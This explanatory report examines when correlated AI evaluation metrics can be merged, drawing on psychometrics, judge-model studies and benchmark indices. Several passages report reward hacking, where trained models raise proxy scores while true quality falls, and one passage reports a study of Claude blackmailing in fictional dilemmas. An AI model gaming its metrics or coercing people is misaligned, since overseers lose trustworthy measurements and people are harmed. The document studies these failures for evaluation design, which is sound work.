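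Leaving out one system at a time shows whether the correlation depends on any single system. For the support assistant, rho stays at 0.93 when the team leaves out A, B, D, E, G or H, but leaving out C or F lowers it to 0.89, just below a cut-off of 0.9. If several systems are variants of the same model, the team should leave them out together, because removing one will have little effect while its near-copies remain.

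The same test can show whether a correlation depends on particular cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranked 12 models by their scores on a benchmark and by how well they predicted the effects of real changes at organisations. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92, but it fell to 0.73 without two of the real changes, both at US banks. With all the changes included, the two rankings had the same top five models and the same bottom three. The model whose rank differed most fell from second to fifth, in a part of the ranking where the scores on real changes were very close.

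Checking the correlation on new prompts is a stronger test than rechecking it with some of the old ones removed. If customers start asking about a new product, the help documents may contain less relevant material, and the assistant may cite real passages correctly while inventing the rest of its answer. A correlation measured on the old questions wouldn't reveal this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training systems through rewards, warns that a reward and a task metric can correlate highly in normal scenarios but diverge under stress.

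New models can also change the overlap, so *BenchScope* recommends recalculating it every three months. A team might instead recalculate it whenever the underlying model changes, since the team's own versions could stay similar for much longer than three months or change completely in a week.

### What happens when a team trains on one metric?

These checks use systems that developers did not necessarily optimize for either metric. Training on one metric can produce behaviour that none of those systems showed.

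Suppose seven of the assistant's ten citations are correct, and the team trains it to increase citation accuracy. The assistant could learn to find better sources, which would probably improve groundedness too. But it could also learn to leave out difficult citations. If it keeps only five easy ones, all correct, citation accuracy rises from 70 to 100 percent while its unsupported claims remain. If no earlier version left out difficult citations, the team can't foresee this from the correlation across A to H.

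This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people target it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a causal form of the problem, in which two measures share a common cause but improving one doesn't change that cause. For example, careful programmers tend to write both good code and many tests, but a language model can add passing tests without improving the code. In another form, a measure is useful up to a point, but raising it further makes the real outcome worse.

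Using one metric to choose among existing versions is usually less risky than training new ones on it. If the two metrics have a linear relation and a Pearson correlation of 0.9, a version that is 2 standard deviations above average on one should be about 1.8 above average on the other, so it is still likely to be better than average on both. Choosing from thousands of automatically generated variants is closer to training, because a search that large can find rare behaviour that exploits the metric.

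Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) summarises the best-known result, from a 2022 paper by Leo Gao and colleagues. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, its quality and the reward model's score at first rose together. Later, quality fell while the score kept rising, which a correlation measured early in training would not have revealed.

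A flawed metric doesn't always lead to this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a metric that adds the same number of points to every output's score gives the wrong values but still ranks outputs correctly. Optimising it would be harmless. The pattern depends on whether the metric's errors favour particular behaviour that the system can produce.

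### How far does a correlation protect against this?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal answer. In the paper, the proxy is the metric used in training, and the true reward is the outcome that the designers want. A proxy is good if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a starting system, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting system.

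They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain - √((1 - r²) × D)) / r,

where r is the Pearson correlation under the starting system, and both gains are in standard deviations under that system. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much behaviour has changed. To calculate it, take each action of the new system, divide how often it occurs by how often it occurred under the starting system, average these ratios over the new system's actions and subtract 1. If the new system always does something that the old one did a third of the time, D is 2. If the old system did it only one time in eleven, D is 10.

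With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.43 when D is 2. When D is 10, the true reward might still rise, but the formula allows a loss of up to 0.42. If the new system does something that the starting system never did, D is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

For the support assistant, r is the correlation across individual answers from the version the team starts training from, not the correlation of 0.93 across versions. If r is 0.49, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, a proxy gain of 1 with a D of 2 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.48. So even when two metrics rank past versions almost identically, the guarantee can still allow a large drop in one when the team trains on the other.

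Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments in which the proxy and true reward correlated under the starting system. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward depended on commute times and the proxy was average speed. The trained system stopped cars from entering a highway so that the cars already on it could go faster, leaving others stuck on the entry ramps. The table gives the true reward in each environment, where higher is better:

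| Environment | Starting system | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty for changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | -12.26 | -29.57 | -10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse than its starting value in all five environments. With the best penalty for changes in behaviour, the true reward rose in every one. However, the researchers tried several kinds and strengths of penalty, and the last column reports those that achieved the highest true reward. A team that had stopped measuring the true reward couldn't have chosen them this way. In the chatbot environment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, so that result shows two automatic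 metrics diverging, and people might not have noticed a decline.

### Recent examples

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a case very similar to the support assistant's. Verma trained a language model to search for information and answer questions, with a reward that added points for correct answers, grounding in the sources and efficient searching. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88 percent, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from an average of 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The model could earn points for answers that looked well supported even when they were wrong.

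Some of the project's evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the drop may be unreliable. As a remedy, Verma multiplied the points for grounding and efficiency by a value that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises with correctness. When Verma instead removed those points and trained only on how closely the answers matched the correct ones, the model made many unnecessary searches and training collapsed.

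Sahoo and Shenk trained a model on legal questions using a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. The responses grew until they reached the length limit, often before giving an answer. The reward had almost no correlation with correctness at any point in training, so this is an example of harm from training on a metric that never tracked the desired outcome, not of a good correlation breaking down.

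Even without training, a prompt change can move one metric and not the other. Wahi reports a prompt edit that made a system use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The two metrics may have risen together when earlier changes improved the system's reasoning, but this edit affected only the wording.

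Whether the correlation holds also depends on how the model is improved. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop Anthropic's model Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22 percent to about 1 percent with the largest and best set of examples, but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training Claude to advise users on their own ethical problems produced a similar improvement on the fictional dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and also improved the audit results.

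So two evaluations can diverge under one kind of training and improve together under another. In a different project, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix ten alignment failures in other models. The best methods improved scores on the benchmarks Claude was working on and on alignment benchmarks it never saw during the search. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Keeping a dropped metric as a check

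If two metrics correlate across existing systems, that may justify running one of them less often, but training on one is a new reason to keep the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general requirement that developers validate a proxy under the kind of selection and intervention it will guide. The support team could use citation accuracy for everyday comparisons and training, and calculate groundedness only before a release or after a major change.

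The team should then check the new version directly instead of waiting for the overall correlation to fall. Suppose it trains a ninth version on citation accuracy, and that version scores 90 percent on citations and 86 percent on groundedness. Rho across all nine versions is still 0.85. But a straight line fitted to versions A to H predicts 95 percent groundedness at that citation accuracy, with a typical prediction error of about 2.3 points. The new version is 9 points below the prediction, which is strong evidence that the relation has changed or doesn't hold at that level of citation accuracy.

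This check works only if the team doesn't also train on groundedness. The team should also avoid using groundedness scores to choose among hundreds of variants, since that would gradually make groundedness another target. Fresh questions help, but they don't solve the problem if the variants have learned to exploit the scoring rule. The team may then need a different check, such as having people compare a sample of answers with the documents.

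## Does a high correlation show that two metrics measure the same construct?

If two metrics measure the same construct and neither is too noisy, their scores should correlate. But a high correlation doesn't show that they measure the same construct, because other things can also produce it. The two properties being measured may share a cause, such as general ability. The metrics may also share a scoring method. If one language model grades two properties of an answer, its overall assessment of the answer may affect both grades. Two properties can also change at the same time for different reasons. If the support team released a better search index and a new citation format in the same update, the index might raise groundedness and the format might raise citation accuracy.

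A rank correlation looks the same in all these cases. Melucci (2018), in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling*, points out that rank correlation can't distinguish observed variables from the hidden ones behind them, or causes from effects. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around the correlation, but the team needs a different kind of data to explain it.

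### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test needs evidence of both convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with independent measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, meaning that it agrees less with measures of other constructs. A correlation can therefore be too high. If a test of honesty correlates with a test of courtesy as strongly as with another test of honesty, we have little reason to think that the first test measures honesty in particular.

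Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways, which is why the measurements need to be independent. If the support team grades groundedness twice with the same model, it is testing reliability. To test validity, it could compare the model's grades with those of people who check the answers against the help documents.

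A classic example of failed discrimination between constructs is a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, who compared a test of "social intelligence" with a test of "mental alertness". Both had sub-tests based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social sub-tests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with mental-alertness sub-tests of a different type at 0.29 to 0.40. Because they were no more closely related to each other than to the other test, the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate construct. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. The reverse mistake, assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, is the jingle fallacy.

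In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings, and grouped them by the concept each was supposed to measure. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated with knowledge benchmarks as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. That could mean that the two labels describe one ability, but general ability could produce the same pattern, and the researchers did not control for it. Benchmarks labelled "bias" or "refusal" often correlated weakly or negatively with others under the same label. This doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours.

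The same data can help identify a mislabelled benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). A team that dropped this score as redundant with a reasoning test might lose little information about bias, because the score may not have contained much.

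### A multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose the support team uses a judge model, meaning a language model that grades outputs, to rate 200 answers for groundedness and completeness. Completeness is how fully an answer covers the customer's question. The two ratings correlate at 0.85, so the team wonders whether it needs both. It then has people rate the same answers:

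| | Groundedness, people | Completeness, people | Groundedness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, people | 0.40 | | |
| Groundedness, judge | 0.60 | 0.35 | |
| Completeness, judge | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Campbell and Fiske compare the correlations in four ways:

- Ratings of the same property by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here they do, at 0.60 and 0.55.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different properties rated by different methods. They are, since both of the latter are 0.35.
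- They should also be higher than the correlation between different properties rated by the same method. This is true for people (0.40) but not for the judge (0.85).
- The properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. This needs at least three properties, because two have only one correlation per method.

The judge fails the third comparison. Its groundedness rating has more in common with its own completeness rating than with people's ratings of groundedness.

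To estimate how much of the 0.85 comes from the method, Campbell and Fiske would subtract the correlation between the same two properties when a different method measures each one. For the judge, this leaves 0.85 - 0.35 = 0.50, so more than half of the correlation appears only when the judge rates both properties. For people, the difference is 0.05.

This subtraction assumes that the ratings are about equally reliable. Noise in people's ratings would lower every correlation that involves them and make the judge's method effect look too large. But noise can't explain the whole effect. To shrink a true correlation of 0.85 to 0.35, people's ratings would need a reliability of about 0.17, even if the judge's were perfect. Correcting the 0.60 for groundedness with that reliability would give 1.46, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

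The table also contains some good news about the judge. Suppose the team puts all the ratings on the same scale and subtracts each answer's completeness rating from its groundedness rating, separately for people and for the judge. An overall impression that raises both of the judge's ratings equally cancels out. The two sets of differences correlate at

(0.60 + 0.55 - 0.35 - 0.35) / √((2 - 2 × 0.40) × (2 - 2 × 0.85)) = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

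When the judge rates an answer higher for groundedness than for completeness, people tend to agree. A team that dropped one of these ratings because of their 0.85 correlation would lose this information.

Method effects were already familiar in 1959. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Correcting for the unreliability of the association tests would raise these correlations to 0.28 at most.

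*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured six personality traits in language models that play the part of users, with three methods for each trait. Of 360 tests on its main dataset, 99 percent showed significant agreement between methods on the same trait, but only 68 percent also passed the second and third comparisons. Researchers who checked only for convergence would have missed the failures on those later comparisons. On two further datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to tell apart from other traits, perhaps partly because the two are close in meaning.

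### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

With many metrics, the table becomes hard to read. Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed a summary for each pair of constructs, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio. It divides the average correlation between measures of different constructs by the typical correlation between measures of the same one:

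ratio = (average correlation across the two constructs) / √(average within the first × average within the second).

A ratio near 1 means that measures of different constructs agree as much as measures of the same construct do. The formula resembles Spearman's correction for noise, but uses agreement between different measures of the same construct instead of reliability. For Thorndike's social intelligence and mental alertness, the ratio is 0.99.

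The most common cut-off is 0.85, which the statistics program SmartPLS uses in its reports. Researchers often allow 0.90 when two constructs are close in meaning. Above the cut-off, they conclude that the measures don't separate the constructs.

For the support team's table, the four correlations between groundedness and completeness average 0.49, and √(0.60 × 0.55) is 0.57. The unrounded ratio is 0.849, so the pair only just passes. But the average includes the judge's correlation of 0.85, which is mostly a method effect. With only the two correlations across methods, the ratio falls to 0.35/0.57 = 0.61. The standard formula treats every measure as a separate method, so it cannot account for two ratings from the same judge. A 2021 revision, HTMT2, uses geometric averages of the correlations, which give less weight to one very high value, and would give a ratio of 0.79 here.

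Calculating the ratio requires at least two measures of each construct, so the team can't do it with only the original pair of ratings. A high ratio, like a high correlation, can mean either that the constructs are the same or that the available measures are too poor to separate them.

### Does a second judge count as a second method?

Human ratings are expensive, so the team may want to use another company's model as its second method. The two judges could then agree because they make the same mistakes.

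Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several automated judges on samples from public benchmarks that include human ratings. Two were "decision models", which, unlike ordinary language models, return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On all seven samples that mainly used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. Noisy human labels could explain part of the gap. But when Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

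Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible case of the same problem with two quite different methods. Models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire, and a panel of judge models rated their actual answers. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the questionnaire correlated with the judges at 0.53 but with human raters at only 0.18. Anyone who compared only the questionnaire and the judges would have found convincing agreement. The evidence is thin, though, because the study covered only 25 models, and Contreras could not rule out that all three were noisy measures of one trait.

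How a benchmark is scored can have a similar effect on whole rankings. Desai and colleagues used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to test whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. When they distinguished three formats, format had about twice the effect of concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they compared judge-scored benchmarks with all the others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and about zero for concept. The benchmarks did not cover every concept in every format, so the regression had to separate the two effects statistically, and their exact sizes are uncertain.

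### Halo in judge models

Psychologists call the judge's problem in the support team's table the halo effect, the tendency for one overall impression to influence every rating. Campbell and Fiske trace the idea to E. L. Thorndike, who in 1920 thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality was unreasonably high.

Correlated ratings aren't enough to show halo, because the properties may really go together. Good writers tend to have both better grammar and better arguments. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real correlation by having 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. The essays were practice for Brazil's national school exam. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill, and then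 correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across skills. If a judge tends to score the same essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, those differences correlate.

The judges' raw scores on different skills correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The leftover correlations were lower, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 and averaging 0.26. A raw correlation therefore greatly overstates halo when the skills are related.

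To find out whether a leftover correlation of 0.26 is high, Sunkavalli compared it with the leftover correlation in trained human raters' scores of English essays. The human figure was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, with an average of 0.15. By Sunkavalli's preregistered test, the judges showed more halo than the human raters, but they exceeded the required margin of 0.10 by only 0.016. The comparison also mixed two languages and two scoring schemes.

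Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed everyone together. The result reversed:

| Leftover correlation between traits | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the matched comparison, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. But the same human scores gave halo estimates of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges were included. This is probably because 11 judges and only two people determined each essay's estimated quality in the joint analysis. If a person liked an essay more than the judges did, all of that person's scores for it would be higher than predicted, which looks like halo even if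 the person considered each trait separately. The matched comparison may therefore be unfair to people, as the first one may have been to the judges. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

Other evidence suggests that halo depends on the type of rater. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how strongly each rater's scores for summaries correlated across four criteria: coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. For crowd workers, every pair of criteria correlated at 0.36 to 0.57, which suggests that one overall impression influenced all four scores. Experts' scores correlated for coherence and relevance (0.52) and for consistency and fluency (0.43), but the correlations for their other pairs were slightly negative. On average, two judge models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did. A team that used crowd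 workers as its human method might therefore add more halo than it removed.

### Scoring properties separately or together

One remedy is to ask the judge about each property in a separate request, so that it doesn't see its other ratings. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The leftover correlation fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Some of the drop could come from noise, because ratings from separate requests have separate random errors, which also lower correlations. Comparing the separate ratings with people's ratings of each skill would help show whether they were more accurate or just less alike.

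Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language-model judges one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once, and their main conclusions about accuracy and shared mistakes stayed the same. The comparison was about accuracy, not halo, so it doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result. But it gives little reason to expect that separate requests will make a judge agree much better with people. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the three models.

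For a redundancy check, the extra cost of separate requests is probably worthwhile. If the support team's correlation of 0.85 falls to 0.50 when the judge rates groundedness and completeness separately, the original value reflected the prompt more than the two properties. The team can then decide how to run its everyday evaluations, where cost matters more.

### Changing one property on purpose

All the methods so far use answers that already exist, in which good properties tend to occur together. A stronger test is to change one property, leave the other alone, and see which metric moves. For groundedness and completeness, the team could edit a set of good answers like this:

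| Edit | Groundedness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Add an invented rule about something the customer didn't ask | Should fall | Should stay the same |
| Remove a correct step that the customer needs | Should stay the same | Should fall |
| Reword the answer without changing its content | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

If the judge lowers its completeness rating because of the invented rule, it isn't rating completeness alone. The last edit is a control. Without it, a judge that changes its ratings after any edit would seem sensitive to both properties.

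The team can test groundedness and citation accuracy in the same way. Swapping the citation links of two sentences should lower citation accuracy and leave groundedness unchanged. Adding an invented refund rule without a citation should lower groundedness and leave citation accuracy unchanged. If both edits have these effects, the metrics don't measure the same construct, even though their rankings of versions A to H had a rho of 0.93.

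*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on judges that decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a finding from one region to all regions or by deleting a "may". Others changed only the wording, order or format. Three people compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence supported. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim. The researchers kept 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve it.

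Seven judge models gave grades, which were then turned into verdicts. The threshold for each judge was set so that at least 90 percent of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have made a difference. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44 percent of the edits that should have changed its verdict. All seven judges detected broadened claims more often than more confident ones (38 and 26 percent on average), though for one judge the difference was only 0.003.

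A judge can therefore be very consistent and still miss most changes in the property it is supposed to measure. Two metrics based on such judges could correlate highly while both miss the same changes. For example, when someone deletes a "may", neither score changes, so the missed change counts as agreement.

When several metrics are measured before and after several kinds of edit, the overall pattern of changes is informative. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, inserted eight kinds of defect into 60 scoring rubrics and measured 17 signals of rubric quality before and after. One signal, a redundancy score, changed only when they added near-duplicate criteria. Another, which measured how relevant the criteria were to the task's goals, changed for seven of the eight defects, so it can help detect a problem but can't identify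 which one by itself. A simple classifier using the changes in all 17 signals identified the right defect 75 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Several of the signals probably correlate across ordinary rubrics, but the classifier could tell the defects apart because the signals responded to them differently.

That relevance signal also rose when Aich and colleagues merged separate criteria into one, a change they consider a defect. Deliberately introducing a defect can therefore show that a metric moves in the wrong direction. A correlation might not reveal this if few existing rubrics had the defect.

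### What does it mean if a metric doesn't move?

Suppose the team adds an invented rule to 50 answers and the groundedness score stays the same. The metric may be insensitive to invented content, but the added rule might also happen to be true, or the scale might be too coarse. A metric that only marks each answer as grounded or not can't give a lower score to an answer that already contained an unsupported sentence. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their judges may detect a change but have no suitable verdict that reflects it. GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the least sensitive judges, used so few distinct grades that the researchers had only two thresholds to choose from.

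Edits can also change more than intended. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without altering their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Most annotators thought the meaning had changed in 67 percent of the first batch of 46 padded sentences. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11 percent. Annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim, so the researchers excluded edits that added detail. Without this kind of human check, the team could blame a metric for responding to a real change in meaning, or for failing to respond when the meaning had not changed.

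Sometimes the team expects a rating to stay the same, such as completeness when the team adds an invented rule. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that it did. If the changes in the completeness rating average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, 50 answers give a 95 percent interval for the average change of about -0.28 to 0.28. With 400 answers, it is -0.10 to 0.10. The team should decide beforehand how small a change it would ignore, and conclude that completeness is unaffected only if the whole interval is within that limit. It should also confirm that the completeness rating falls when someone removes a necessary step, because a metric that never changes would also pass the first test.

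Two metrics measure different things if an edit reliably lowers one while the other stays within the limit, provided the second is known to respond to other edits. Matching responses are weaker evidence that two metrics measure the same thing, because they cover only the edits that the team thought of trying. The metrics may also measure different properties that the same edit changes.

A halo effect can also make the two ratings respond alike. The judge may lower both after either edit, even though people confirm that each edit changed only one property. The ratings are nearly interchangeable in that case, but groundedness and completeness are still different properties. Dropping one rating would leave the team with a single number that measures neither well. The team would do better to change how it scores them, perhaps by counting unsupported sentences and missing steps instead of asking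 the judge for two overall ratings.

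## How are metrics merged, and what does merging do to the ranking?

Merging two metrics means reporting one number instead of two. The support team could drop either groundedness or citation accuracy, or combine them into a composite. Even when two metrics rank versions almost alike, the merging method can change which version ranks first. The table compares versions F, G and H with the ninth version, which the team trained on citation accuracy. The ninth version scores 86 percent on groundedness and 90 percent on citations.

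| Method | F | G | H | Ninth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only groundedness (%) | 88 | 90 | 91 | 86 | H |
| Keep only citation accuracy (%) | 79 | 85 | 84 | 90 | Ninth |
| Average rank among all nine (9 is best) | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | G and H |
| Average standardised score | 0.74 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.18 | H |
| Latent scale (estimated overall ability) | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.36 | Ninth |
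| Regression on human ratings | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 0.92 | H |
| Worst standardised score | 0.67 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 0.54 | H |

To standardise a score, the team subtracts the metric's average and divides by its standard deviation. Across A to H, groundedness has an average of 82 and a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and citation accuracy has an average of 72.6 and a standard deviation of 9.6 points. G's groundedness of 90 is 1.08 standard deviations above average. The regression row uses weights of 70 percent for groundedness and 30 percent for citation accuracy, which are assumed to come from human ratings.

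The average standardised scores of G, H and the ninth version differ by less than 0.03. If groundedness varies by 2 points between repeats, that alone moves the average by 0.14, so the three are in effect tied. The methods also make different assumptions:

| Method | Main assumption | Can a strength hide a weakness? | If a version lacks one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one metric | The other metric is enough for the decision | Yes, if the weakness is on the dropped metric | No problem, unless it lacks the metric the team kept |
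| Average ranks | Every step in rank is worth the same | Yes | The team must compare only versions with the same scores |
| Average standardised scores | One standard deviation is worth the same on each metric | Yes | The team must fill the gap or average what is left |
| Latent scale | One ability drives all the scores | Yes | The model uses the other scores, with more uncertainty |
| Regression | The ratings reflect what the team wants | Yes, depending on the weights | The team must fill the gap or refit the formula |
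| Worst component | The scales are comparable and every part is essential | No, but it ignores strengths | The result is only an upper limit |

### Averages and worst scores

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which covers the same choices in ranking countries, notes that outliers don't affect ranks. However, a system's average rank depends on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose the team adds a poor version that scores 60 percent on groundedness and 84.5 percent on citations. It ranks below G but above H on citations, which improves G's average rank relative to H's. G now leads, although neither system's scores have changed.

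Standardised scores keep the size of the gaps between models, so an extreme result has more influence than it would with ranks. Averaging raw percentages gives more influence to metrics with a wider spread. Among the physical-reasoning benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan audited, the standard deviation across models was 19.8 points on Where2Place and 6.1 on CV-Bench. An improvement of one standard deviation on Where2Place would therefore add more than three times as much to a raw average as the same improvement on CV-Bench.

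In a weighted average, the weights determine how much of a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. The OECD handbook makes this point and warns that people usually choose weights to express importance instead. The ninth version is 5 points (0.68 standard deviations) worse than H on groundedness and 6 points (0.63 standard deviations) better on citations, so the two differences nearly cancel.

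A geometric average, which for two scores is the square root of their product, makes it harder for a high score to offset a low one. A system that scores 95 and 50 has an ordinary average of 72.5, just above a system that scores 72 on both, but its geometric average is 68.9. Ranking systems by their lowest score prevents any offsetting, but the scores must be comparable. With raw percentages, the ninth version would rank first because its lowest score is 86, against 85 for G and 84 for H, but with standardised scores it comes last of the four because 86 is a modest result for groundedness.

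How a team handles missing scores can matter as much as the formula. Suppose nobody measured G's citation accuracy. If the team fills the gap with the average of the other versions, which is zero after standardising, G falls to 0.54 and ranks below F. G gets 1.08 if the team averages only the scores G has. *BenchScope* was missing under 5 percent of the entries in its pass-or-fail data, and filled them with each model's average on the items it had attempted. That works if the missing items are no harder than the rest.

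Another solution is to compare two systems only on benchmarks for which both have scores. Navasardyan and Davtyan did this for their four selected benchmarks with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. The system with the higher score on a benchmark won the comparison, however small the gap. This gave 4,231 comparisons among 51 systems. Six of the top ten systems, including the top four, had scores on only three of the benchmarks. Every system had scores on RefSpatial-Bench and VSI-Bench, so each of these six lacked either MindCube or BLINK, and a poor result on the missing benchmark could lower its rank.

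### A latent scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI merges dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the framework. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

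expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-a(C - D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

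The fitting procedure estimates all these values together from the available scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19 percent of the possible combinations. A model that wasn't tested on the hardest benchmarks doesn't automatically rank higher, because the formula accounts for difficulty. But developers may publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards.

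Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports results for 264 models. It also includes a simple case of dropping a metric. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in about 40 percent of them. If a model has scores on both the first and second versions, only the second score counts.

The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent after rescaling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed at 130 and 150 to set the scale, so they have no interval. Every other model has a 90 percent interval that shows its uncertainty relative to those two.

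For the support assistant, a simplified version of this method converts each percentage to log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), which turns the curve into a straight line. The team standardises the log-odds against versions A to H to get one estimate of ability per metric, then averages the two estimates. The ninth version now wins because a percentage point counts for more near the top of the scale. For example, going from 84 to 90 percent on citations counts as much as going from 60 to 72.

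The index assumes that one number describes capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not literally true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These differences don't appear in the index, so a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its field.

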